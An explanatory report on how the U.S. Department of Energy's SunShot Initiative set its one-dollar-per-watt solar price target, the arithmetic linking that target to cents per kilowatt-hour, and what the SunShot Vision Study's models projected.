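# How SunShot's One-Dollar-per-Watt Solar Target Was Derived and Divided into Component Targets

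## What SunShot was and what a dollar per watt measures

The SunShot Initiative was a U.S. Department of Energy (DOE) program to make solar electricity competitive with other sources by 2020, without subsidies. Energy Secretary Steven Chu launched it on 4 February 2011. The goal was to cut the total cost of photovoltaic systems, which turn sunlight directly into electricity, by about 75%. For large plants that meant roughly $1 per watt, or about 6 cents per kilowatt-hour, according to DOE's launch press release, *DOE Pursues SunShot Initiative to Achieve Cost Competitive Solar Energy by 2020* (2011). Six months earlier, in DOE's workshop paper *$1/W Photovoltaic Systems* (2010), DOE staff had proposed $1 per watt as the price at which solar could compete with wholesale electricity nearly everywhere in the country.

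The name SunShot recalls President Kennedy's "moon shot", the 1961 pledge to land a man on the moon within the decade. The first awards were modest, at $27 million for nine projects, compared with the more than $1 billion DOE had spent on solar research over the previous ten years. Spending then grew to nearly $900 million over three years, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Tackling Challenges in Solar* (2014). SunShot also covered concentrating solar power, in which mirrors heat a fluid to drive a turbine, but that technology had its own price target, separate from the one dollar per watt.

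The Office of Energy Efficiency and Renewable Energy (EERE), the Advanced Research Projects Agency–Energy (ARPA-E), which funds high-risk research, and the Office of Science, which funds basic research, all took part in SunShot. EERE oversaw the initiative and its Solar Energy Technologies Office managed it, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *About SunShot Initiative*. EERE and ARPA-E had jointly issued the 2010 workshop paper. SunShot's director, Ramamoorthy Ramesh, named all three DOE organizations in his preface to the U.S. Department of Energy's *SunShot Vision Study* (2012), which analyzed what would follow if solar prices fell as far as planned. He wanted the initiative to cover research from basic science to applied development.

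In September 2017, the U.S. Department of Energy (DOE) announced that large solar plants had reached the target of 6 cents per kilowatt-hour three years early, according to DOE's *The SunShot Initiative*. Cents per kilowatt-hour and dollars per watt measure different things, so a plant can do well on one and badly on the other.

### The parts of a solar plant

A photovoltaic plant's modules, or panels, contain cells of silicon or another semiconductor that turn light into direct current (DC), which flows one way. The cells are wired together and sealed, usually behind glass. The grid carries alternating current (AC), which repeatedly reverses direction, so the plant needs an inverter to convert DC into AC. It also needs a transformer to bring the electricity to the right voltage. DOE grouped the inverter and transformer as power electronics.

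Everything else is balance of system, or BOS. BOS hardware includes racks, wiring, monitoring equipment, and the trackers that turn modules to follow the sun. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Vision Study* also counted shipping and land as "hard" BOS. The rest is soft costs, which include design and engineering, finding customers and sites, installation labour, permits, inspection, grid connection, financing and contracts.

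Cheaper solar cells don't lower permit fees. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Revitalizing American Competitiveness in Solar Technologies* (2012), a set of slides on SunShot's first year, lists more than 18,000 local jurisdictions with authority over solar permits and land-use rules, and more than 5,000 utilities with their own programs for connecting systems to the grid. As hardware became cheaper, soft costs made up a larger share of the total price. By 2014, DOE put them at up to 64% of the price of a home system.

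DOE did not always define BOS the same way. In the glossary of the *Vision Study*, BOS means everything except the modules, including the inverter. The chapter on photovoltaics treats power electronics as a separate category. DOE used that three-way split when it divided the dollar into 50 cents for the module, 10 for power electronics and 40 for BOS.

### Watts, kilowatt-hours and capacity factor

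A watt is a unit of power, the rate at which a plant delivers electricity. A kilowatt-hour is the amount of electricity delivered at a rate of 1,000 watts for one hour. The U.S. Energy Information Administration's *What is the difference between electric generation capacity and electricity generation?* gives the example of a generator with a capacity of 1 megawatt (a million watts), which produces 1 megawatt-hour if it runs at full power for an hour and half a megawatt-hour if it runs at half power. Dollars per watt measures the price of the capacity to produce the kilowatt-hours that households and utilities buy.

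A solar module's capacity rating comes from a standard test. The tester shines light of 1,000 watts per square metre, roughly full sun, on the module at a specified temperature and measures the output in "peak watts". In 2010 a standard silicon module converted about 15% of the light into electricity, so one square metre was rated at about 150 watts, and a kilowatt of modules covered a little under 7 square metres.

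This rating is in DC, because the test measures the module's output before it reaches an inverter. Inverters have an AC rating, and a plant's DC and AC ratings seldom match. Modules spend little time at full output, so developers usually install more module capacity than the inverters can handle. They accept some lost output at midday for a higher and steadier output during the rest of the day. The Annual Technology Baseline's *Utility-Scale PV*, a data set from the National Laboratory of the Rockies (formerly the National Renewable Energy Laboratory, or NREL), assumes 1.32 watts of modules for each watt of inverter. At that ratio, a plant with 100 megawatts of modules has an AC rating of 75.8 megawatts.

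The same plant therefore has two prices per watt. *U.S. Utility-Scale Solar* (Seel, Mulvaney Kemp and colleagues, 2025) reports that the average large U.S. plant that opened in 2024 cost $1.61 per AC watt, or $1.22 per DC watt. The solar industry tends to quote the DC figure, while electric utilities tend to quote the AC figure. SunShot's target was one dollar per DC watt, in 2010 dollars. Comparing it with a modern AC price makes solar look about a third more expensive than it is, before any correction for inflation.

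Night, clouds and low winter sun keep solar plants from delivering their rated power all year. A plant's capacity factor is its actual output over a year as a share of what it would produce at full rated power for all 8,760 hours. Among large U.S. plants with trackers, the median capacity factor through 2023 was 25%, measured against the AC rating, though individual plants ranged from 7% to 35%.

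A solar system with 1 kilowatt of inverter capacity would produce 8,760 kilowatt-hours a year if it always ran at full power. At a capacity factor of 25%, it produces 2,190. SunShot's target is priced per watt of module capacity, so this figure must be divided by 1.32, which gives about 1,660 kilowatt-hours per kilowatt of modules. Seel and colleagues found average capacity factors of 17% in the least sunny U.S. regions and 31% in the sunniest, so one plant can produce almost twice as much electricity as another with the same price per watt.

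### Price and manufacturing cost

DOE's documents use "cost" and "price" rather loosely. The press release uses "cost", while the *Vision Study* mostly uses "price". The one-dollar target is a price, the amount per watt that a buyer pays for a finished plant. pv magazine's *US to cut installation costs to $1/watt with SunShot initiative* (2011) reported the week after the launch that it covers equipment, labour and a profit margin for the developer.

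A module can cost far less to make than it sells for. In 2010 the cheapest producers of silicon modules cited costs of $1.10 per watt, while typical module prices ran from $1.50 to $2. In the 2010 workshop paper's breakdown of a module priced at $1.70 per watt, about 62 cents is profit margin, spread over the stages that make the silicon wafer, the cell and the module.

In March 2011 the manufacturer First Solar was already saying that it could make its modules for less than $1 per watt, according to Scientific American's *SunShot*. SunShot's goal was still a long way off, because this was only the factory cost of one component. The magazine estimated that installation at least doubled it.

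Prices also move for reasons that have little to do with technology. Module prices rose between 2005 and 2008, when purified silicon was scarce, and had returned to their long-term trend by 2010. Shortages and gluts that a research program can't control can therefore affect whether it meets a price target.

### From dollars per watt to cents per kilowatt-hour

Analysts compare solar plants with gas or coal plants using the levelized cost of energy (LCOE). This is the cost of building and running a plant over its lifetime, divided by all the electricity it produces. Both the costs and the electricity are discounted, so a dollar or a kilowatt-hour in year 25 counts for less than one in year 1. LCOE is measured in cents per kilowatt-hour.

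The 1-kilowatt system shows how much this adds to the price per watt. At $4 per watt, the system costs $4,000. It produces 1,660 kilowatt-hours a year, or about 50,000 over the 30-year life that DOE assumed, which works out to 8 cents per kilowatt-hour. DOE estimated that the LCOE of a large plant in 2010, also at $4 per watt and without the federal tax credit, was 18 cents in Phoenix and 24 cents in New York City. Maintenance and the ageing of the modules (DOE assumed a loss of 1% of output a year) explain two or three cents of the gap. Most of the rest is tax and the return that lenders and investors require for tying up their money for decades.

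The price per watt is only one input to the LCOE. The others include sunshine, the direction the modules face, running costs, the life of the plant, interest rates and tax. SunShot equated $1 per watt with 6 cents per kilowatt-hour, but this holds only for particular values of the other inputs.

### What systems cost in 2010

The *Vision Study* treats three sectors separately. Residential systems sit on house roofs, and commercial systems sit mostly on the flat roofs of shops and other large buildings. Utility-scale plants stand on the ground and feed the grid directly. The prices in the table are in dollars per DC watt, and each sector's LCOE range spans the values for the two cities.

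| Sector | Typical size | 2010 price, *Vision Study* | 2010 price, January 2012 slides | 2010 LCOE without tax credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residential | 3–5 kilowatts | $6 | about $6.50 | 22–28 cents |
| Commercial | tens of kilowatts to several megawatts | $5 | about $5.50 | 25–34 cents |
| Utility-scale | a few to hundreds of megawatts | $4 | about $4 | 18–24 cents |

Much of the spread in price comes from scale. The developer of a large plant buys modules in bulk, often from a manufacturer that also builds the plant. A module for a house typically passes through several distributors, each adding a markup, and the installer has to find and sign up each customer to sell only a few kilowatts.

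Commercial systems were a dollar per watt cheaper than residential ones, yet the last column shows that their electricity cost as much or more. DOE attributed this to a higher cost of capital for businesses and to differences in taxes and system performance.

These 2010 prices are benchmarks, or modelled prices for a typical system, and DOE's own figures differ somewhat. Sales data provide a rough check on the rooftop numbers: systems on the customer's side of the electricity meter averaged $6.20 per watt in 2010, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *About the Challenge*. For utility-scale plants, the *Vision Study* uses a benchmark of $4 but also cites an average of $3.80 for late 2010, with the best projects at about $3. The workshop paper gives $3.40. The baseline affects the size of the cut required to reach $1 per watt, which is 75% from $4 but 71% from $3.40.

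## How the Department of Energy arrived at one dollar per watt

DOE staff made the case for $1 per watt in a paper for the workshop "$1/W Systems: A Grand Challenge for Electricity from Solar", held in Washington on 10 and 11 August 2010. The paper opens with a disclaimer that it represents no existing, planned or proposed government policy, but Chu adopted its target six months after the workshop.

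DOE staff estimated that a system installed for $1 per watt would produce electricity for 5 to 6 cents per kilowatt-hour, cheap enough to compete with wholesale power nearly everywhere in the country. The paper states this argument in one sentence and does not show the calculation. Most of it takes the $1 target as given and divides it into cost limits for each part of a plant.

The U.S. Department of Energy's *Vision Study* describes the goal as parity with baseload rates, the price of electricity from plants that run around the clock, which DOE estimated at 6 cents. So DOE started from the price of electricity and looked for the plant price that would match it. Neither the study nor the workshop paper explains why the result was exactly $1.00 per watt and not 90 cents or $1.20. The workshop paper's numbers do lead to about a dollar, but only for a plant with roughly average sunshine.

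### The wholesale price as a benchmark

The wholesale price is what utilities and other bulk buyers pay power plants for electricity, before delivery to homes and offices. *The Prospect for $1/Watt Electricity from Solar* (Lushetsky, 2010) put the national average at 5.72 cents per kilowatt-hour. John Lushetsky, who managed DOE's solar program, presented it as slides on the workshop's first day. His average is within the range DOE staff gave for a one-dollar-per-watt system.

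The wholesale price of electricity is hard for solar to beat. Rooftop systems compete instead with the retail price, which includes delivery, and Lushetsky expected home systems to be broadly competitive with residential rates by 2015 even without the federal tax credit. He expected large plants with a 10% tax credit to match wholesale prices in the most favourable conditions by 2014, but not across the country until 2030.

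Low American electricity prices made the test even harder to meet. The workshop paper compares U.S. wholesale prices with those in Germany, Italy and Japan. Manufacturers were concentrating on countries where expensive electricity and high subsidies already made solar attractive, so a module that sold well in Germany could still be far too expensive for a utility in Ohio.

An average wholesale price is a rough benchmark, though, because a photovoltaic plant, unlike a coal plant, can't deliver electricity at night. DOE staff imagined solar meeting all of the country's conventional electricity needs, but only in combination with affordable storage, which the one-dollar target doesn't cover. The benchmark can also change. RenewEconomy's *Now US says solar PV to be cheaper than fossil fuels* reports a later speech in which Chu put gas-fired electricity at around 5.5 cents, thanks to the shale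 gas boom, and gave the solar goal as 6.5 cents. On those figures, solar could have met its goal and still cost more than gas.

### The conversion, worked through

A simplified formula links the price of a plant to the price of its electricity:

**LCOE = (price per watt × fixed charge rate + yearly upkeep per watt) ÷ yearly kilowatt-hours per watt**

The fixed charge rate is the share of the plant's price that the owner must recover each year to repay investors and give them a return. For comparison, a borrower with a 30-year, $100,000 mortgage at 8% interest pays about $8,900 a year, which is a fixed charge rate of 8.9%. The payments add up to almost 2.7 times the loan.

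This is why financing matters so much to solar plants, which need no fuel and incur nearly all their costs at the start. Electricity from the $4-per-watt plant of 2010, for example, costs about 8 cents per kilowatt-hour before financing and upkeep. At a fixed charge rate of 8.8%, the owner must recover 35 cents per watt each year. Upkeep adds 2 cents, under the U.S. Department of Energy's (DOE's) assumptions for 2010. Dividing the total of 37 cents by the 1.66 kilowatt-hours that each watt produces in a year gives about 22 cents per kilowatt-hour, within the 18 to 24 cents of DOE's full model. The short formula omits tax details and the ageing of the modules, among other things, but it is close enough to test the one-dollar claim.

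The 8.8% comes from the workshop paper. Its introduction gives a cost of 5 to 6 cents per kilowatt-hour, but the paper also has a table that breaks down the cost of electricity from a one-dollar-per-watt plant. The table lists 3.6 cents per kilowatt-hour to pay for the plant and 0.3 cents for upkeep. It gives the total as 3.8 cents, presumably because of rounding. DOE staff did not comment on the difference between 3.8 cents and 5 to 6 cents.

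The table assumes a capacity factor of 28% for 2016, and the one-dollar column probably uses the same figure. Each watt of capacity would then produce 2.45 kilowatt-hours a year (0.28 × 8,760 hours). At 3.6 cents per kilowatt-hour, that brings in 8.8 cents a year towards the plant's cost of one dollar per watt, or 8.8%. The same calculation gives 8.4% for the table's 2010 column and 8.6% for 2016, so DOE staff seem to have used similar financing assumptions for all three. Upkeep comes to 0.7 cents per watt a year.

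The owner of a one-dollar-per-watt plant therefore has to recover 9.5 cents per watt each year, and the price of the electricity depends on how many kilowatt-hours the plant produces in that year. In the next table, the capacity factor is the plant's output relative to its DC rating, because the one-dollar target is also per DC watt. The last column uses a higher fixed charge rate, 10.5%.

| Capacity factor | Yearly kWh per watt | LCOE at 8.8% (cents/kWh) | LCOE at 10.5% (cents/kWh) |
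|---|---|---|---|
| 28% | 2.45 | 3.9 | 4.6 |
| 23% | 2.01 | 4.7 | 5.6 |
| 20% | 1.75 | 5.4 | 6.4 |
| 18% | 1.58 | 6.0 | 7.1 |
| 13% | 1.14 | 8.3 | 9.8 |

Under the financing implied by the workshop paper, 5 to 6 cents corresponds to capacity factors of about 18% to 22%. This range is more believable than 28%, because even in the sunniest U.S. regions, today's average capacity factor of 31% against the AC rating is only about 23% against the DC rating. The U.S. Department of Energy also arrived at about 23% for large photovoltaic plants in its long-range modelling. At the workshop, Lushetsky gave a different conversion, 4.5 cents for the one-dollar system, which would fit a capacity factor of 24%.

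DOE thus had three answers to the same question in August 2010: 3.8 cents, 4.5 cents, and 5 to 6 cents. The highest was the safest to publish, and it left some room for expensive financing. Lushetsky assumed that investors in large plants would require an average after-tax return of 8.2% to 9.9% a year. Over 30 years, ignoring other tax effects, that return implies a fixed charge rate of 9.1% to 10.5%. The 8.8% rate behind the workshop paper's table is slightly below this range, which makes it more favorable to solar.

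The formula can also be solved for the plant price needed to match the average wholesale electricity price of 5.72 cents. The required plant price is $1.51 per watt at a capacity factor of 28%, $1.06 at 20%, almost exactly $1.00 at 19%, and 66 cents at 13%. One dollar is the round number in the middle of this range and a reasonable choice for a typical site, but the formula doesn't produce a unique target. A slightly different assumption about sunshine or interest would have justified 80 cents or $1.30.

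"Nearly everywhere" is the weakest part of the claim. In the least sunny U.S. regions, where the DC capacity factor is about 13%, a one-dollar plant would produce electricity for more than 8 cents per kilowatt-hour. It could compete there only if local wholesale prices were well above the national average. The workshop paper's main cost chart doesn't show whether solar could compete nearly everywhere, because it compares the cost of solar in Phoenix, one of the best sites in the country, with a national price.

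### Why concentrating solar power could cost $3.60 per watt

The U.S. Department of Energy wanted concentrating solar power to reach the same target as photovoltaics, 6 cents per kilowatt-hour or less, but the corresponding installed price was $3.60 per watt instead of $1. At $3.60 per watt, a photovoltaic plant with a capacity factor of 20% would produce electricity for more than 18 cents per kilowatt-hour.

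The difference comes from storage. A concentrating plant with more mirrors than its turbine needs at noon can store the surplus heat in tanks of molten salt and use it after sunset. Andasol 1, a 50-megawatt plant in Spain, holds enough heat in 28,500 metric tons of nitrate salts to run for about 7.5 hours. The extra mirrors and tanks raise the plant's price but not its rated power, which depends on the turbine. They therefore raise both the price per watt and the number of kilowatt-hours each watt produces.

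The target plant in the U.S. Department of Energy's *Vision Study* costs $3.60 per watt. It has 14 hours of storage and a capacity factor of 67%, so each watt produces 5.87 kilowatt-hours a year, which works out to 61 cents per kilowatt-hour of annual output. A photovoltaic plant that costs $1 per watt and has a capacity factor of 19% produces 1.66 kilowatt-hours per watt each year, so it costs almost the same, 60 cents per kilowatt-hour of annual output.

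Upkeep costs more for a plant with a turbine and fields of moving mirrors. DOE estimated it at 2.9 cents per kilowatt-hour and expected it to fall to about 1 cent by 2020. That leaves 5 cents of the 6-cent target for investors, or 29 cents per watt each year, which is 8.2% of $3.60. At the 8.8% implied by the workshop paper, the plant's LCOE would be 6.4 cents, slightly above the target.

In 2010, a concentrating solar power plant with six hours of storage and a capacity factor of 43% had a price of $7.20 per watt. SunShot aimed to halve that price, a smaller cut than the 75% that photovoltaics needed. But the plant also had to produce over 50% more electricity per watt, so its price per kilowatt-hour of annual output had to fall by 68%. In 2009, DOE had set a goal of 9 cents per kilowatt-hour by 2020 for this technology and had planned research towards it with the industry and the national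 laboratories. SunShot lowered that goal by a third, to 6 cents.

The two technologies can have the same LCOE without being equally useful. The U.S. Department of Energy acknowledged that LCOE misses part of the value of a plant that can deliver power when demand peaks. A kilowatt-hour bought for 6 cents in the evening is worth more to a utility than one bought for 6 cents at noon.

### The gap, and why DOE expected it to stay open

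Large photovoltaic plants cost about $8 per watt in 2004. DOE's workshop paper put the 2010 price at $3.40 and projected that it would fall to $2.20 by 2016 without a new program. The price had been falling by about 13% a year, and DOE staff expected the decline to slow to about 7%. Reaching $1 by 2017 would require a decline of 16% a year.

They expected the slowdown because they thought the leading module types were approaching their limits. Even if manufacturers of silicon modules reached 80% of the theoretical maximum efficiency for a single cell and cut wafer thickness from 180 microns to 80, the module would still sell for around 73 cents per watt. That would leave about 27 cents of the dollar for the rest of the system, including racks and inverters. Improving the cell would not lower the prices of glass, aluminium and silver, which are commodities. Thin-film cadmium telluride modules,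 the main rival to silicon, might get down to 63 cents on optimistic assumptions. Lushetsky told the workshop that a 50-cent silicon module could take until 2030, and a 50-cent cadmium telluride module until 2021.

DOE staff then had to explain why private investors would not pay for something better. Venture capitalists had invested heavily in solar over the previous five years, but mostly in technologies that a company could sell within two to four years, while government incentives lasted. Investment by venture capital and private equity firms fell in 2009. The financial crisis had made it hard to sell shares in young companies to the public, so investors could not get their money out, and many preferred to keep supporting their existing companies rather than back new ones. Established manufacturers also had little reason to take risks, because they could earn good money in Germany or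 Japan by improving the modules they already made.

That left a gap for federal research money to fill, and DOE staff said such money had earlier helped launch the electronics and biotechnology industries. Kelly (2011) used this argument in *The FY 2012 Budget Request*, repeating the claim about 5 to 6 cents and wholesale prices almost word for word. In these slides, Henry Kelly, the second-ranking official in EERE, asked Congress for $457 million for solar energy, up from $243 million in 2010. SunShot's share was $425 million, according to *SunShot initiative targets grid-parity PV by 2020* (2011).

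The argument about private capital persuasively explains why investors would avoid a radically new solar cell that might take ten years to pay off, but it doesn't show that reaching one dollar per watt required such a cell. U.S. Department of Energy (DOE) staff based that claim on their forecast that gains from step-by-step improvement would run out, which soon looked too pessimistic. DOE slides from January 2012 show the spot price of silicon modules falling from $1.68 per watt in the last quarter of 2010 to $1.03 a year later, already below the workshop paper's forecast of $1.05 for 2016.

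In the same slides, DOE made a different case about capital. In 2010 the United States attracted 76% of the world's venture capital and private equity investment in solar, but only 9% of the debt finance. DOE now presented the country as good at inventing solar technology but poor at manufacturing it. That problem has more to do with financing factories than with funding research.

### A later deadline and a higher starting price

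The workshop paper set a goal of a demonstration by 2017. By then, developers were to have tested all the key components and installation methods in systems of at least 5 megawatts, and manufacturers were to have their first orders for equipment capable of delivering $1 per watt. The paper also required materials abundant in the earth's crust and components that owners could recycle. The systems could be on the ground or on buildings.

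By the launch, the U.S. Department of Energy had moved the deadline to the end of the decade and changed the goal from a demonstration to a price for utility-scale plants. An appendix to the workshop paper had already modelled how much solar the country would build if the price reached a dollar by 2020. With three more years, the price had to fall from $3.40 by about 11.5% a year instead of 16%, which was slower than it had fallen since 2004. But reaching a dollar per watt in ordinary commercial plants is harder than reaching it in a first set of orders.

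The starting price also changed, from $3.40 in the workshop paper to $4 in the *Vision Study*. One chart in the U.S. Department of Energy's January 2012 slides shows an intermediate figure of $3.80, although DOE labels that chart as estimates made in 2010. The $3.40 and $3.80 versions both have the module at $1.70 and the power electronics at 22 cents, so the whole increase between them is in the balance of system, which went from $1.48 to $1.88.

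DOE was revising its estimate of what solar plants had cost in 2010, while the plants themselves were not becoming more expensive over this period. The balance of system is the hardest cost to estimate because it has many parts. The workshop paper was already inconsistent about this cost. One of its appendix tables puts the balance of system at $2.20 for 2010, which would have made the total $4.12.

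None of this changed the target, because DOE had derived it from the price of electricity, not the price of solar plants. If the goal had only been a 75% cut, a baseline of $3.40 would have meant a target of 85 cents. The higher baseline did make the job look bigger, since DOE now had to cut the price by $3.00 per watt instead of $2.40.

The figure in cents was less fixed than the figure in dollars. It was 5 to 6 cents in the workshop paper and Kelly's budget slides, and about 6 cents at the launch. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Rooftop Solar Challenge to Induce Market Transformation* (2011), a call for funding applications that June, again gave 5 to 6 cents, along with ranges for rooftop systems of 6 to 8 cents for commercial buildings and 6 to 9 for homes. DOE later stated its targets in cents alone.

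### Early disbelief

Many people who followed the industry doubted that anyone could install solar for a dollar per watt. RMI's *Is $1 a Watt Solar Achievable?* describes a flurry of press coverage of the question and vigorous argument in the comments on articles at the trade sites Greentech Media and Renewable Energy World. Some critics objected to the specific figure.

The industry's own plans gave grounds for doubt. First Solar, the leading maker of cadmium telluride modules and one of the cheapest producers in the world, had told investors in June 2009 that it aimed to make modules for 52 cents per watt. Lushetsky translated that into a selling price of 63 cents, which was 13 cents more than the 50 cents DOE allotted to the module in its one-dollar target. To reach its goal, First Solar had to raise the efficiency of its modules from about 11% to more than 14%.

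DOE officials were cautious about the goal. Lushetsky opened his talk with a joke about how hard it is to predict the future, and ended by warning that module prices might not keep falling as they had. He expected that on the industry's current path, unsubsidized solar would still cost over 50% more than the average wholesale price of electricity, even in the sunniest places. According to pv magazine, Chu said at the launch that meeting the goal, "if it's achievable," would give companies and installers a huge world market.

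DOE agreed with the sceptics that existing technology would not reach a dollar per watt in time, and used this to justify the program. The 2012 *Vision Study* makes the same argument by comparing the SunShot prices with those DOE expected from gradual improvement. The argument is coherent, but it made the goal hard to criticize, because evidence that the industry was far from a dollar also counted as evidence that it needed SunShot.

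RMI, a nonprofit that works on clean energy, answered its own question with "a cautious yes". It had worked with DOE staff over the previous year to bring the industry together at workshops on this problem, so it was not a neutral judge. It reasoned that solar companies had cut their costs substantially before and could continue to do so with better factories, more efficient cells, more durable components and better installation. It was less confident about local building codes, lenders' demands and grid connection rules, which better solar cells would not simplify. The dispute over the exact figure mattered less to RMI, because at 2011 prices the industry would struggle to grow quickly without help from governments and utilities.

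## What the SunShot Vision Study tested

The U.S. Department of Energy (DOE) published the *SunShot Vision Study* in February 2012, a year after Chu launched the initiative. Its almost 300 pages of models and cost tables take as given the one-dollar figure that DOE staff had proposed in August 2010. The study assumed that solar prices would reach the SunShot targets by 2020 and modelled what would follow: how much solar the country would build, what it would replace, and whether the grid could handle the added solar power.

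Work on the study began before SunShot existed. In June 2009, DOE started a "Solar Vision Study" with more than 140 representatives of solar companies, utilities, financial firms, universities and other organizations. DOE sent out a draft for review in June 2010, two months before the one-dollar workshop, and later based the SunShot Vision Study on the revised draft.

The U.S. Department of Energy's SunShot Vision Study examined how large a share of the electricity market solar could win at SunShot prices if wind, gas and other competitors stayed on ordinary cost paths. In his preface, Ramesh called the result a "best case" for solar, not a prediction that it would beat its competitors. In a two-page summary that June, the department said solar could provide "as much as 14%" of the country's electricity by 2030 if SunShot met its goal.

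### The three models

The main model, the Regional Energy Deployment System (ReEDS), divides the 48 contiguous states into 134 areas and simulates the expansion of their power system to 2050 in two-year steps. In each step it finds the combination of new power plants and transmission lines that meets demand at the lowest total cost of construction, upkeep and fuel. To keep the problem small enough to solve, analysts at NREL reduced the year to 17 blocks of time, with four for each season and one for the 40 summer hours with the highest demand.

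ReEDS selects technologies based on more than their LCOE, because each region also needs spare capacity for demand peaks, breakdowns and passing clouds. A photovoltaic plant supplies little power during an evening peak, so the cheapest combination may also include a gas plant, and the model includes the cost of both.

Some inputs favoured large photovoltaic plants. The U.S. Department of Energy represented each area by the site where such a plant would produce the most electricity. It also priced plants with trackers at $1 per watt, although the official target was for plants with fixed modules, which cost slightly less. However, it added 12 cents per watt to that price for connection to the grid.

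The SunShot Vision Study used a different model for rooftop systems, because homeowners don't choose solar panels to minimize the cost of the national grid. The Solar Deployment System (SolarDS) first estimates how long a rooftop system would take to pay for itself, given local sunshine, electricity rates, loan payments and tax breaks. For a business, this payback time is how long money would take to double at the system's rate of return, or about seven years at 10%. The model then uses surveys and expert estimates to set the share of customers who would ever buy a system with that payback time.

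SolarDS spreads these purchases along an S-shaped curve, which rises slowly at first, then faster, and levels off as the market fills. It then applies the result to the country's buildings, excluding shaded and otherwise unsuitable roofs. DOE fed the resulting rooftop capacity into ReEDS as a fixed input.

The third model, GridView, is a commercial program that power companies use to schedule their plants. It works hour by hour, so it can reveal problems that would not show up in 17 blocks of time. DOE used it to simulate the 2050 power system produced by ReEDS, including limits on how fast plants can change their output and how much power can flow between areas.

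DOE ran the models for two price paths. The reference case used forecasts by the engineering firm Black & Veatch, in which solar became cheaper slowly. In the SunShot case, prices fell in nearly a straight line to the 2020 targets and then stayed there for 30 years. The U.S. Department of Energy gives these inputs in 2010 dollars per watt:

| Technology | 2010 | SunShot, 2020–2050 | Reference, 2020 | Reference, 2030 | Reference, 2050 |
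|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utility-scale photovoltaics | $4.00 | $1.00 | $2.51 | $2.31 | $2.03 |
| Commercial rooftop | $5.00 | $1.25 | $3.36 | $2.98 | $2.64 |
| Residential rooftop | $6.00 | $1.50 | $3.78 | $3.32 | $2.96 |
| Concentrating solar power | $7.20 | $3.60 | $6.64 | $5.40 | $4.78 |

The concentrating solar plants in the SunShot case also have more than twice as much storage from 2020 onward, so the price gap understates the difference in value.

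### Solar at 14% and 27% of demand

Solar supplied less than 0.1% of U.S. electricity in 2010. Its share rose to about 1% by 2030 in the reference case, and to 14% by 2030 and 27% by 2050 in the SunShot case. The next table gives capacity in gigawatts (GW, billions of watts) and yearly output in terawatt-hours (TWh, billions of kilowatt-hours).

| SunShot case | 2030 capacity | 2030 output | 2030 share | 2050 capacity | 2050 output | 2050 share |
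|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rooftop photovoltaics | 121 GW | 164 TWh | 3.5% | 240 GW | 318 TWh | 5.9% |
| Utility-scale photovoltaics | 181 GW | 341 TWh | 7.3% | 391 GW | 718 TWh | 13.4% |
| Concentrating solar power | 28 GW | 137 TWh | 3.0% | 83 GW | 412 TWh | 7.7% |
| All solar | 329 GW | 642 TWh | 13.8% | 714 GW | 1,448 TWh | 26.9% |

In the study's 2030 scenario, photovoltaics have about 11 times the capacity of concentrating solar power but produce less than four times as much electricity, because the concentrating plants have storage and are in the sunniest deserts.

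At first, the extra solar electricity mostly replaced gas. In 2030 the SunShot case had 572 TWh more solar than the reference case, 378 TWh less gas, 106 TWh less wind and 39 TWh less coal. Solar output is high around midday, when demand is also high and utilities run their more expensive gas plants. By the time solar supplies about 14% of demand, it has covered much of the midday peak, and the grid needs other plants most in the evening. After that, additional solar in the model mainly replaces new coal plants.

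That delay limited the early climate benefit. Power plants emitted 8% less carbon dioxide than in the reference case in 2030 and 28% less in 2050. Their 2030 emissions were only 3% below the actual 2010 level, because much of the new solar power went to meeting growing demand.

The U.S. Department of Energy also estimated that the average retail price of electricity in 2030 would be 0.6 cents per kilowatt-hour lower in the SunShot case than in the reference case. Building and running the power system would cost about $3.15 trillion in the SunShot case and $3.31 trillion in the reference case, with future costs discounted at 7% a year. The 5% saving doesn't account for the cost of upgrading local distribution grids or the government and industry spending needed to bring solar prices down.

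In the GridView simulation, the 2050 grid met demand and kept its reserves in every hour of the year, but 5.3% of its wind and solar output was wasted. More than half of this waste occurred between April and June, mostly around midday, when available solar, wind and hydropower were near their peak and demand was low. Storing the surplus or sending it elsewhere would have cost more than the electricity was worth.

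This was a fairly lenient test of feasibility. The simulation assumed that a single operator, or a set of perfectly functioning markets, controlled all of the country's power plants. None of the models covered local distribution lines, where rooftop systems can cause voltage problems.

### The 2010 forecast

The 14% figure predates SunShot. For the one-dollar workshop, NREL had already run ReEDS and SolarDS assuming that photovoltaics would cost $1 per watt by 2020. The U.S. Department of Energy reported a projected 389 GW of photovoltaics by 2030, compared with 40 GW in the reference case. The text gives this as 14% of the country's generation capacity, but the accompanying table shows that it was 14% of the electricity generated.

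| Photovoltaic capacity | 2010 modelling | *Vision Study* |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | more than 100 GW | 50 GW |
| 2030, utility-scale | 232 GW | 181 GW |
| 2030, rooftop and other distributed | 157 GW | 121 GW |
| 2030, total | 389 GW | 302 GW |
| 2050, total | 592 GW | 632 GW |

The *Vision Study* had 22% less photovoltaic capacity in 2030 but still reached 14% because concentrating solar power made up the difference. Photovoltaic capacity was lower partly because the study assumed higher prices for rooftop systems. In 2010 the analysts had assumed $1 per watt for systems on commercial buildings and on new or resurfaced houses, and $1.40 for systems on other houses. The *Vision Study* used $1.25 for commercial buildings and $1.50 for houses. It also capped how fast utility-scale solar could grow, which limited large photovoltaic plants until 2030.

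The agreement on 14% is weak confirmation because both exercises used the same two models. DOE had not reviewed the 2010 cost figures for nuclear and fossil plants, and described them as placeholders.

### How much depended on the dollar

DOE acknowledged that its results were sensitive to the assumptions. In *Sensitivity of Utility-Scale Solar Deployment Projections in the SunShot Vision Study*, Eurek, Denholm and colleagues (2013) measured this sensitivity by running 45 variations in ReEDS. They looked at large photovoltaic plants and concentrating solar power together, and left rooftop solar unchanged in most runs. The runs in the table use SunShot prices for solar unless otherwise stated.

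| Case | Utility-scale solar, 2030 | Utility-scale solar, 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| SunShot case, photovoltaics at $1.00 per watt | 209 GW | 475 GW |
| Photovoltaics at $1.50 | 176 GW | 331 GW |
| Photovoltaics at $2.00 | 85 GW | 117 GW |
| Reference case, photovoltaics at $2.51 in 2020 | 11 GW | 35 GW |
| No growth in electricity demand | 154 GW | 236 GW |
| Cheaper gas, no coal retirements, cheaper wind and geothermal, more variable sunshine | 175 GW | 229 GW |
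| The same four changes and no growth in demand | 86 GW | 90 GW |
| No fixed limit on solar growth | 342 GW | 511 GW |

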